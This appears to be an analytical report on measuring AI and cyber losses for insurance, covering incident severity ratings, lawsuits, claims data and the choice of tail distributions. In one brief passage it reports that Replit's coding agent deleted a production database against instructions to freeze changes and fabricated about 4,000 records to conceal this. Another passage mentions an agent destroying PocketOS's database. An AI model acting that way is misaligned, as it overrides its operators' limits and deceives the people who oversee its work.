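Insurers can spread hurricane risk across regions, but one software flaw can affect customers everywhere. FDD (2026), a US think tank, argues that private insurers therefore cannot diversify cyber risk and that the government should provide reinsurance. The research institute of Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, also holds that extreme cyber events are too large for private companies to carry, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. Johansmeyer disagrees and considers government schemes hasty because past losses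 have been modest. But 27 years without a $200 billion event is weak evidence against one, since a loss expected once every 127 years would be missing from a record that long about 80% of the time.

Much smaller losses could also disrupt the market. A Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 cost insurers an estimated $100 million to $1 billion, too little to trigger the bonds through which investors share catastrophe losses (Willard, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*). In *Cygenesis* (2026), Howden Re expects prices to rise sharply after a loss comparable, relative to premiums, to a moderate year for US property insurers, such as 2008. Ten reinsurers hold about 87% of the cyber reinsurance market, so if even one withdrew, insurers could be left short of cover. In the model Howden Re uses, a cyber loss as severe for insurers as the 2005 or 2017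 hurricane season has a return period of only 10 to 18 years.

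## AI incident databases: severity on a five-level scale

AI incident databases seldom contain the dollar losses, counts of stolen records or insurance claims that researchers can use to study cyber losses. For most recorded AI incidents, the closest thing to a measurement of severity is a rating from 1 to 5 in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. These ratings, if accurate, would show how many incidents exceed a few fixed sizes. They would not show how far the worst incidents exceed the largest of those sizes, and the average harm can depend almost entirely on how bad the worst incidents are.

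### How a language model rates harm

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two requests that the tracker sends to a language model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model summarises the AIID's reports on an incident and identifies each type of harm. In the second, it rates how severe each harm was, without seeing the commentary in the original reports, which had contributed to wrong ratings.

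The tracker began with ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, based on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists three later additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. An incident with no reported harm of a given type scores 1 ("negligible") for that type, so a 1 for financial loss can mean a loss of $5,000, no loss, or a loss that journalists did not report.

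The scale originally ran from 0 to 10. In June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) team replaced it with five levels and reclassified every incident. MIT FutureTech publishes detailed criteria for the five levels, in a version adapted for a survey of experts. The criteria for two of the ten types are:

| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | none, or under $10,000 | none to minor injuries |
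| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | mass casualties, up to 1 million |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion or more | more than 1 million deaths |

No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* gives another version in which level 4 extends to $100 billion.

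The same level can also mean different amounts of harm for different types of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who ran the expert survey, write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that "authoritarian lock-in", for example, is at the same level as 1 million deaths but may be closer in harm to 100 million deaths. Mylius likewise intends the ratings only for comparisons within one type of harm. Ratings pooled across all types therefore have no common unit.

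### The June 2026 data

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses an export of the tracker dated 10 June 2026. The export contains 1,498 incidents, each with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten types, or 44,940 ratings in all. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5. The other 322 have a rating of 2, 3 or 4, or a 0, which the researchers treat as no recorded severity.

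Those ten incidents are hard to reconcile with the published criteria. If each caused a direct loss of at least $100 billion, together they cost at least $1 trillion, nearly three times the total for the 24 cyber catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list. Either the tracker uses lower cut-offs than the expert survey, or the model counted something other than direct losses, such as a fall in a company's market value.

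The export also has fields for the number of people involved, which Giudici and colleagues did not use in their calculations. Unlike ratings, these counts have no top level, so an analyst could fit a tail to them, as others have done with breach records. But the counts depend on what journalists report and how editors group cases, as in the earlier example of chatbots and suicide.

### How reliable the ratings are

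Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He published that estimate in April 2025, when the scale had 11 points, so it does not apply directly to the current five-level scale.

In a later pilot, two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.31 between them. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 0.31 is conventionally only "fair", although kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree if most ratings fall in the same level. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with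 each other, but this is an undemanding standard given the reviewers' low kappa.

The pilot also provides almost no information about the top level, where errors matter most. A random sample of ten incidents from the June export would have only about a 6.5% chance of including even one with a 5 for direct financial harm. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just 0.5% of the other 1,488 incidents, that would account for about seven of the ten 5s. The model could also have missed some true 5s, since, according to the pilot's report, language models can crowd their ratings into a narrow part of a scale. The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a better model and revised instructions, so the number of 5s may change without any change in the incidents.

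### What accurate ratings could show

A rating is a censored observation because the analyst knows only that the loss lies between two cut-offs or above the last one. The analyst can still fit a curve by choosing the parameters that make the observed number of incidents in each level most probable. If S is the survival function, a loss falls in a level between a and b with probability S(a) − S(b), and in a top level that starts at T with probability S(T).

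We calculated how 1,000 accurately rated incidents would divide among the levels under the three curves from the earlier example, with level 4 extending to $100 billion.

| Level | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 203 | 495 | 500 |
| 3 | 794 | 495 | 480 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Even these broad levels would rule out the exponential, and the number of incidents in level 4 would help distinguish the lognormal from the power law. But if the lognormal were true and the model rated just 3% of level 3 incidents one level too high, level 4 would contain about 20 incidents, as it would under the power law.

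The published figures for direct financial harm give only two points on the survival function. At most 22% of incidents cost more than $10,000, and 0.67% reach level 5. If level 5 starts at $100 billion, a power law through both points has a tail index of about 0.22, far below most of the estimates for cyber losses. A lognormal through the same points has a mean of about 10^20 dollars, more than all the wealth in the world. Neither result is credible as an estimate of AI losses, which is further evidence that the ratings do not match the published dollar cut-offs.

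### The open top level

Suppose instead that the ratings are accurate and that level 5, the only level with no upper limit, starts at some loss T. If losses above T follow a power law with tail index α, their average is αT/(α − 1). Multiplying this average by 0.67%, the share of incidents in level 5, gives that level's contribution to the mean loss per incident. This is our own calculation, not a published estimate.

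| Tail index above T | Average loss in level 5 | Contribution to the mean per incident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5T | 0.01T |
| 1.5 | 3T | 0.02T |
| 1.1 | 11T | 0.07T |
| 1 or less | unlimited | unlimited |

The same ten ratings are compatible with every row. More incidents would improve the estimate of the 0.67%, but no number of ratings would show which row is right, because losses of T and 1,000T both receive a 5. An analyst could extend a curve fitted to the lower levels, but would have to assume that the curve continues beyond T.

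Uncertainty about T, the lower bound of level 5, makes this worse. With a tail index of 1.5, level 5 adds $2 billion to the mean loss per incident if T is $100 billion, but only $2 million if the model in practice gives a 5 to losses above $100 million.

Levels with an upper limit are much less sensitive to the tail. In level 3, which covers $1 million to $100 million, the average loss would be about $10 million with a tail index of 0.5 and $2.7 million with an index of 1.5.

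### What numerical weights assume

To calculate an average or a trend from severity ratings, an analyst has to give each level a weight that represents the average harm of its incidents. When the top level has no upper limit, its weight implies an assumption about the tail. If harm above the level 5 threshold, T, follows a power law, a weight of 3T implies a tail index of 1.5, and a weight of 11T implies 1.1. If the index is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless there is a maximum loss, so no finite weight is correct.

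*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weights 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and 2025 by severity. Negligible incidents have a weight of 1, minor ones 3, substantial ones 10 and severe ones 50. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were negligible and 39 minor, so 96% fell in the two lowest levels. Three were substantial and none was severe.

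With these weights, the three substantial incidents make up 17% of the total score. If each level instead counted for 100 times the one below, as the dollar cut-offs suggest, they would make up 88%. With the first set of weights, the score mainly measures how many incidents there were, and with the second, it mainly measures when those three happened.

Abraham and colleagues found a marginal upward trend in the weighted series (p = 0.078) but none in the plain count (p = 0.775), and suggest that incidents may be becoming more severe. But in another model in the same paper, the number of incidents clearly rises (p = 0.007), so the contrast between frequency and severity may not be real. The ratings also measure impact on national security, which the researchers used as a stand-in for severity. The deaths of a Tesla driver in 2016 and a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 did not count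 as severe. By our calculation, giving those two incidents the weight of 50 would turn the upward trend of 0.011 points a month into a downward one of about 0.005. The researchers acknowledge this weakness in the ratings and recommend a validated crash severity scale.

### Methods that use only the order of the levels

Some researchers avoid choosing weights. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk assessment framework based on incident data, and Giudici and colleagues apply its severity score, AIH, to the tracker. They plot the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each level and measure the area under the curve. Direct financial harm scores 0.306, and malicious content has the highest direct score, 0.359.

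AIH does not fully avoid treating the levels as numbers, although Giudici and colleagues present it as a way to do so. If straight lines join the points on the curve, the area is (2r + 1)/12, where r is the mean rating on the scale from 0 to 5. This matches their score of 0.2499 for direct environmental damage, where nearly every incident is rated 1. AIH therefore ranks types of harm exactly as their mean ratings would. Every step on the scale counts equally, so an incident that moves from 4 to 5 raises the score as much as one that moves from 1 to 2, although the published cut-offs for those steps are $100 billion and $10,000, respectively.

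They also calculate multidimensional Gini indices, which measure how unevenly incidents are distributed across the severity levels for direct, indirect and inferred harm together. Environmental harm has the highest index, at 0.4612. By our calculation, the maximum with five levels and three kinds of harm is 0.4619, reached when every incident has the same rating. Environmental harm comes close to this because almost all of its ratings are negligible. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1. The index ignores which level the incidents are in, so it would be just as high if the negligible ratings had all been catastrophic.

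Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the highest-ranked types may deserve closer examination. These results are a poor reason to put environmental harm first. AIH is more useful for roughly comparing types of harm, but neither method gives an expected loss, because a ranking does not show how much worse one level is than another.

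### How selective reporting changes the tail

Even perfect ratings would describe only the incidents in the database. Thompson notes that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, and larger ones are probably more likely to attract journalists. Suppose the chance that an incident enters the database grows in proportion to x^γ, where x is its severity. If true severities follow a power law, their density is proportional to x^(−α−1). The density of the recorded severities is then proportional to

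x^(−α−1) × x^γ = x^(−(α−γ)−1).

The recorded severities again follow a power law, but with tail index α − γ. If α is 1.3 and γ is 0.4, the recorded incidents have an index of 0.9. A γ of 0.4 means that a tenfold rise in severity makes an incident about 2.5 times as likely to enter the database.

We calculated what the same γ does to the mean under each curve.

| True curve | Recorded incidents follow | Effect on the mean |
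|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a gamma distribution | 1.4 times too high |
| Lognormal with σ = 1.8 | a lognormal with the same σ | 3.6 times too high |
| Power law with α = 1.3 | a power law with index 0.9 | infinite instead of 4.3 times the threshold |

The bias in the tail index disappears above a certain incident size, because the chance of recording an incident cannot exceed 100%. If the database includes 1% of incidents that cost $10,000 and γ is 0.4, it includes all incidents that cost more than $1 billion. Above that size the data follow the true index, but few if any incidents are large enough to show it. γ could also be negative if companies settle their largest losses confidentially, which would make the tail look thinner than it is.

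Selective reporting can't push the database's total harm above the true total if the recorded severities are correct, because the missing incidents would only add harm. But an analyst who multiplies the average recorded severity by an estimate of all incidents, recorded or not, can greatly overestimate expected annual harm. The average describes mostly large incidents, while the count includes small, unreported ones.

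The recorded severities alone are not enough to estimate γ, because a true index of 1.3 with a γ of 0.4 produces the same records as a true index of 0.9 with no selection. Distinguishing the two cases requires a more complete record of the same kind of incident.

### A check against California's vehicle reports

Autonomous vehicles are one of the few areas with such a record. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AIID over 85 months.

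The AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers also used each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062, which means agreement was only slightly better than chance.

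Part of this poor result was unavoidable because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the state's data. In the other 39 months, we calculate that the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The two records also differ in scope, since the AIID series includes incidents outside California and Tesla crashes under human supervision.

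News coverage can still distort trends in the AIID. After Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions in the state's data fell to nearly zero. But vehicle incidents in the AIID rose slightly over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to a spike in media coverage.

The comparison is good evidence that the AIID is not a complete record of how often collisions happen. The comparison does not measure γ, because it uses incident counts, not severities. To measure γ, researchers would need to know how severe each reported collision was and whether it also appears in the AIID.

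### No direct fit to AI incident severity

We found no published study that fits exponential, lognormal and power-law curves to the severity of incidents in the AIID, the MIT tracker, the AIAAIC repository or the OECD monitor.

The closest work on AI measures wrong answers instead of incidents. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight language models 10,000 factual questions each. Other language models judged the severity of each error on a scale from 0 to 4, in steps of 0.5. A stretched exponential, whose tail can fall more slowly than an exponential's, fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four, and an exponential for the other four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale with eight positive values cannot support claims about a far tail.

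The study also shows that a coarse scale can lose a lot of information. Wang ranked the models by how quickly their errors became rarer with severity, then repeated the ranking with fewer levels. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, the number the MIT tracker uses. Wang also extrapolated from each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17.

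Even a good fit to the ratings would not determine the tail of the harm itself. In Wang's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B make errors equally often, but with each additional point of severity, errors become about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B. To convert these rates into tail indices, we would have to assume that they continue beyond the end of the scale and decide how much more harm each point represents.

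| Harm multiplies with each point by | Tail index, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tail index, Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The mean harm is finite for both models in the first row, for only one in the second, and for neither in the third. If each additional rating point multiplies the harm by a constant factor, an exponential curve in ratings becomes a power law in harm. That factor can't be estimated from the ratings.

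## AI losses in dollars: lawsuits, fraud and agent failures

Dollar losses have no maximum, unlike severity ratings, but few AI losses have a published amount, and those that do are mostly large or unusual. One copyright settlement is so much larger than the other individual losses that the average depends mainly on whether the analyst includes it.

### Incidents and lawsuits record different harms

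Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research institute, studied incident databases, federal lawsuits and insurers' filings for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). Hinton (2026) gives their main counts in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models.

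A curve fitted to losses from these lawsuits would therefore mostly describe disputes about how companies built their models, and one fitted to the incidents would mostly describe fake content, much of which has no obvious price. We could learn little from either about a company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports on the same 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits and notes that companies deploying AI barely appear in them.

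Counts of AI lawsuits vary by source. Trout and colleagues searched a litigation database at George Washington University for cases about generative AI, chatbots and similar systems, and kept 217 of 411 cases. They also cite a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, but none of these counts shows how large the losses were.

### Losses that insurers record under other names

Insurance claims have amounts, but insurers seldom label them as AI losses. The business insurer Allianz Commercial found that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data, although businesses ranked it second among all risks in the company's 2026 survey. According to its press release, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), insurers may record AI losses under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers executives against lawsuits.

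Allianz distinguishes four types of loss. In a direct loss, the AI system causes the harm, for example by giving wrong advice. In a related loss, AI is involved but something else causes the harm, such as executives exaggerating what their AI can do. An accelerated loss involves criminals who use AI, and a dependency loss grows because a company relies on AI and has no good fallback.

The effect of mislabelling on the tail depends on which AI-related claims insurers miss. If they overlook AI equally often in small and large claims, the count is too low but the tail index is right. If they investigate AI's role mainly in large claims, the losses labelled as AI-related have too heavy a tail because small ones are missed more often, as with selective reporting in incident databases.

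Dependency losses could have the opposite effect, because insurers may file even very large ones as ordinary outages. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a large retailer whose supply chain platform, which used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work, failed. Its distribution centres had to switch to paper. Allianz's head of AI claims thinks that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. Suppose such an outage costs $30 million but would have cost $10 million with a good fallback. An analyst could reasonably record an AI loss of zero, $20 million or $30 million.

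The few amounts Allianz gives are also ambiguous. In its press release, Allianz mentions vehicle accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over AI disclosures, and puts "total insurance industry losses" from these cases at around $100 million. Hinton reads this as about $100 million for each case. With so few large losses on record, the choice between these readings would noticeably change a fitted tail.

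Some losses never enter claims data because the policy excludes them, so the insurer has no payment to record. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to US liability policies, although RAND has no data on how many have done so. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are in effect regulating AI by withdrawing cover. The federal incident database that Trout and colleagues propose might capture some of the excluded losses.

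Insurers' records can also understate the largest losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. When an insurer pays up to its limit, its record of the claim is censored, giving only a lower bound on the loss. Anthropic also warns in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance available, and discloses that some of its promises to compensate others have no cap.

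Allianz sells insurance against these risks, so it has an interest in stressing hidden losses. But Trout and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is under policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Claims under such policies can easily be recorded as something other than AI losses.

### Four documented cases

We put together four cases for illustration.

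| Case | Published amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement over pirated books | $1.5 billion | agreed compensation |
| Deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, 2024 | about $25 million | money lost to fraudsters |
| More than 400 scams in Australia, 2023 | $8 million | victims' reported losses |
| Business database deleted by Replit's coding agent, 2025 | none | no figure |

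The Arup figure is our conversion of the £20 million that Hinton reports the company lost after a deepfake video call tricked an employee in Hong Kong. The AI Incident Database treats the Australian scams, which reportedly used AI, as a single incident. The $8 million it lists for them may be in Australian dollars, which would make the loss smaller but hardly affect the results. Trout and colleagues describe how Replit's agent deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and made up about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

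The three published amounts total $1.533 billion, and the settlement makes up 98% of that. Including the settlement raises the mean from $16.5 million to $511 million, a factor of 31.

The missing figure for the Replit deletion matters much less. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* assumes that the assets exposed to an agent average between $2,000 for customers who mostly look things up and $250,000 for those who run financial operations. If the Replit deletion cost $250,000, the mean of all four cases would be $383 million. Including that loss would raise the total slightly but lower the mean by a quarter. A database that adds more minor agent failures could therefore show falling average severity while total harm increases.

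The same paper uses 31 public cases to set the scale of its dollar losses. Its references include a 2026 incident in which an agent destroyed the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, but also a 2017 Amazon cloud outage and the trading firm Knight Capital's software failure, neither of which involved an AI agent. Experts accepted 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged, but the paper acknowledges that this does not confirm the dollar amounts.

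Our table can't be used to fit a tail, because we picked well-known cases, the amounts measure different things, and one amount is missing. The Hill estimator would give a tail index of 0.31 for the two losses above $8 million, but that number would only reflect our choice of cases.

### What counts as one incident

An insurer that covers AI developers has to include Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in its data, but an analyst who studies harm from the behaviour of AI systems could leave it out, because the dispute was about how people obtained and used books to build one. The settlement is also a transfer from Anthropic to the copyright holders, and the original harm may have been larger or smaller than the amount paid.

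A class settlement also combines many claims. If $1.5 billion were split equally across 500,000 works, the loss per work would be $3,000, and an analyst who recorded each work as a separate loss would see no large losses. But one legal decision can make all those claims payable together. RAND calls a related risk "legal shock", in which a ruling makes a common AI practice grounds for legal action against many companies at once.

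Fraud raises the same problem. The 400 Australian scams cost an average of about $20,000 each. The AI Incident Database (2025) also groups reports of an investment fraud called "Quantum AI" under one incident, although the fraud reportedly began around 2020 and spread across many countries. The recorded incident can keep growing for years as editors link more reports to it. The FBI attributes $893 million of losses in 2025 to AI-related cybercrime, which would be about 45,000 frauds at $20,000 each.

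Market losses can be larger still. In a flash crash, some traders lose what others gain, so the value of the trades far exceeds the net loss. In shareholder lawsuits over AI claims, the figure also depends on whose loss is counted. If a company's market value falls by $10 billion and its insurer later pays a $100 million settlement, the investors' loss is 100 times the insurer's. US investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Hinton.

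We recalculated the table of documented losses under different definitions. The last row adds an invented $100 billion fall in one company's market value.

| Definition | Events | Largest loss | Mean | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement excluded, each Australian scam separate | 401 | $25 million | $82,000 | 76% |
| Settlement included, each Australian scam separate | 402 | $1.5 billion | $3.8 million | 98% |
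| Settlement excluded, scams as one event | 2 | $25 million | $16.5 million | 76% |
| Settlement included, scams as one event | 3 | $1.5 billion | $511 million | 98% |
| As above, plus the FBI total as one event | 4 | $1.5 billion | $607 million | 62% |
| Settlement and scams, plus a fall in market value | 4 | $100 billion | $25 billion | 98% |

The mean differs by a factor of about 300,000 between the first and last rows. Splitting the scams lowers the mean by a factor of more than 100 but leaves total harm unchanged. Expected annual harm also stays the same if the analyst counts frequency in the same units as severity. Multiplying the average loss per campaign by the number of individual victims would give a far higher figure.

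Counting losses by victim or by campaign also changes the shape of the tail. Suppose every victim loses exactly $20,000, and the number of victims per campaign follows a power law with a tail index of 0.9 and a minimum of 10. No loss exceeds $20,000 if each victim counts as a separate loss. If each campaign counts as one loss, the probability that a loss exceeds $20 million, which takes more than 1,000 victims, is (10/1,000)^0.9, or 1.6%, and the mean loss is infinite. Counting by victim only moves the heavy tail from severity to frequency, because the expected number of losses a year is then infinite.

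An insurer that covers millions of households, rather than a few, can't price each fraud separately and has to consider whole fraud campaigns. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurance policies specify which shared causes make several losses count as one event.

### Falling incident rates and rising maximum losses

Trout and colleagues use different evidence for the two trends they report, an 80% fall in incidents per unit of use and a rise in the worst single losses. To calculate the fall, they averaged four measures of incidents (the AIID, lawsuits, and safety disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic) and compared the result with an index of users, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the usage index rose 19.26-fold.

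The fall in the ratio from 2023 to 2025 is fairly robust. When the researchers dropped any one data series, the 2025 ratio was 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. When they dropped one or two, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception relied only on company disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

The size of the fall is much less certain. There are only three annual values, and the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked, so it can rise because companies look harder for misuse. Consumer products also dominate the usage index, while failures inside businesses often stay private. Dropping one series doesn't correct a bias that the others share. In the only single-provider comparison, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 and its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions to messages fell by only about 12%.

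The evidence for larger losses is mostly examples. The researchers cite the Air Canada refund, the solar company's suit against Google, and a growing number of wrongful-death suits. They think each wrongful-death suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite experiments in which AI capabilities improved faster than reliability, and Anthropic's Mythos models, which found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

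These are good reasons to expect larger losses, but they don't establish that the tail has already become heavier. The lawsuits contain allegations, and the ability to exploit software is not a loss. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, so the Air Canada chatbot case was not the worst AI incident up to 2022. The trend is therefore more convincing for language models than for AI as a whole.

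The largest loss can also grow while the severity curve stays the same, because more incidents give more chances of an extreme one. Under a power law, the typical largest loss grows as the number of incidents to the power 1/α. With 3.77 times as many incidents, it would be 3.8 times as large if α is 1 and 6.7 times as large if α is 0.7. Neither increase is large enough to explain the difference between a refund and tens of millions of dollars, but those two cases are not the largest losses of their years.

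Losses could also grow without a heavier tail. If companies let agents handle ten times as much money and every loss grew tenfold, the mean would rise tenfold but the tail index would stay the same.

### How total harm can rise while the incident rate falls

The number of incidents is the amount of use times the incidents per unit of use, so it can rise while the rate falls. Trout and colleagues found that the number of incidents rose 3.77-fold from 2023 to 2025, so total expected harm would have nearly quadrupled even if mean severity had stayed the same. For harm per unit of use to stay constant, mean severity would have had to rise about fivefold, though this estimate ranges from 3.2-fold to 8.9-fold depending on which data series the analyst drops.

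A heavier tail can produce such an increase while ordinary incidents hardly change. For the next table, we assumed that losses in 2023 followed a power law with a tail index of 1.5, a threshold of $10,000 and a cap of $1 billion. For 2025, we changed only the tail index.

| Tail index in 2025 | Median loss | Mean loss | Harm per unit of use (2023 = 1) | Total harm (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
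| 1.5 | $16,000 | $30,000 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | $18,000 | $55,000 | 0.36 | 6.9 |
| 1.0 | $20,000 | $125,000 | 0.82 | 16 |
| 0.8 | $24,000 | $460,000 | 3.0 | 58 |

If the index falls below about 0.96, each unit of use causes more expected harm than in 2023, despite the 80% fall in the incident rate. Even at 0.8, the median is only about 50% higher than in 2023, so someone tracking typical incidents could easily miss the change.

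If the index fell from 1.5 to 1.0, an analyst would need about 50 losses above the threshold from each year for the expected difference to just reach significance at the 5% level. Even then, the test would miss the change about half the time. The analyst would also need to select and measure losses the same way in both years, which is not possible with the lawsuits, frauds and agent failures on record.

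## AI risk models that assume a tail instead of fitting one

AI losses are too few and too inconsistently recorded to fit a tail, so people who model AI risk usually choose a curve in advance. All three curves are in use, mostly chosen for convenience or by analogy. A different choice can change the results as much as it did in the earlier example with invented losses.

### Three models, three curves

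*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) models AI catastrophes as a random number of events, each with a random severity. As "one simplest case", it uses an exponential distribution of severity with an unspecified mean, because this makes the model memoryless and easy to analyse. Exponential severity is also memoryless, so a catastrophe that has already cost $100 billion has the same expected further cost as one that has cost $1 million so far. A cascade behaves in the opposite way, because existing damage causes further damage.

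Their general model allows other curves but requires a finite mean and a moment-generating function, a formula from which the mean, variance and other moments can be derived. This strictly rules out both the lognormal and the power law, because their tails fall too slowly for such a function to exist. But the results about expected losses need only a finite mean, and those about variance need a finite variance, which a power law has if its tail index is above 2. Neither set of results would hold with an index of 0.7. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the tail properties of each type of AI catastrophe are unknown and cite research on similar models with heavier tails.

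*Damage Distributions*, a page of the online Delegation Risk Framework, models the harm an AI agent could cause with lognormal distributions. It recommends distributions rather than single figures because rare, severe events may dominate the expected loss, but gives no reason for preferring the lognormal. The medians range from $100 for a small infrastructure failure to $10 million for a death, and σ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. A data breach has a median of $200,000 and a σ of 1.2.

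Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) use power laws in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. They simulate a regulator that can handle only about half of the risk reports it receives, and compare ways of choosing which to handle. The damage that each report warns of has no particular unit. We calculated the means in the last column.

| Source of report | Reports per month | Smallest damage | Tail index | Mean damage |
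|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 25 | 100 | 3 | 150 |
| Crowdsourced testing | 12 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Experts | 5 | 500 | 1.5 | 1,500 |

The researchers say they made this choice because power laws often describe large events in complex systems, and because a few of the problems found in large public tests of AI models account for most of the risk. They chose the parameters to resemble earlier studies qualitatively and did not fit them to losses. The program probably used a version of the curves that starts at zero, which differs from the description. That version implies an average damage of 206 for randomly selected reports, close to the simulation's average of 205, whereas the table implies 382.

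The regulator ranks reports by the logarithm of damage times accessibility (how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem), which reduces the tail's influence on the results. An expert report at the 99.9th percentile of damage gets roughly twice the priority of a typical one, although the damage it describes is at least 60 times as large. If the researchers had measured the total harm prevented, a few extreme reports could have dominated the comparison.

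They also tested two of the policies on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations with toxic content. This did not test the power law, because they set the damage of each conversation at 500 times its highest toxicity score, which cannot exceed 1. The maximum damage in the real data therefore equaled the smallest damage in an expert report.

### Replacing the curve for a data breach

We replaced the lognormal for data breaches in *Damage Distributions* with a power law that has the same median, $200,000. The median alone doesn't determine a power law, so we also matched the 95th percentile. This is $1.4 million with a σ of 1.2, but $2 million according to the page's rounded 90% range of $20,000 to $2 million, so we tried both values.

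| Curve | 95th percentile | Mean | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $0.9 million | $289,000 | $2.0 million |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.2 (original) | $1.4 million | $411,000 | $8.2 million |
| Power law, α = 1.17 | $1.4 million | $770,000 | $41 million |
| Power law, α = 1 | $2.0 million | infinite | $100 million |

The first power law almost doubles the mean and multiplies the 99.9th percentile by five. Rounding $1.4 million up to $2 million is enough to make the tail index exactly 1 and the mean infinite. Capping each loss at $1 billion would bring that mean down to about $1.0 million.

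The assumed σ matters even more than the choice of curve. Chong and colleagues found values between 2.9 and 3.4 for recorded cyber losses. A lognormal with the same median and a σ of 2.9 has a mean of $13 million and a 99.9th percentile of $1.6 billion. Part of that spread comes from differences between companies, which a single company can ignore when it estimates its own losses. But a σ of 1.2 assigns little probability to an unusually bad breach.

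The page's adjustment for correlated damage doesn't correct this. It multiplies the total by 1.3 when several types of damage tend to occur together, which raises the mean and every percentile by 30%. Correlation leaves the mean of the total unchanged and makes very large totals more likely.

### Borrowing a curve from another risk

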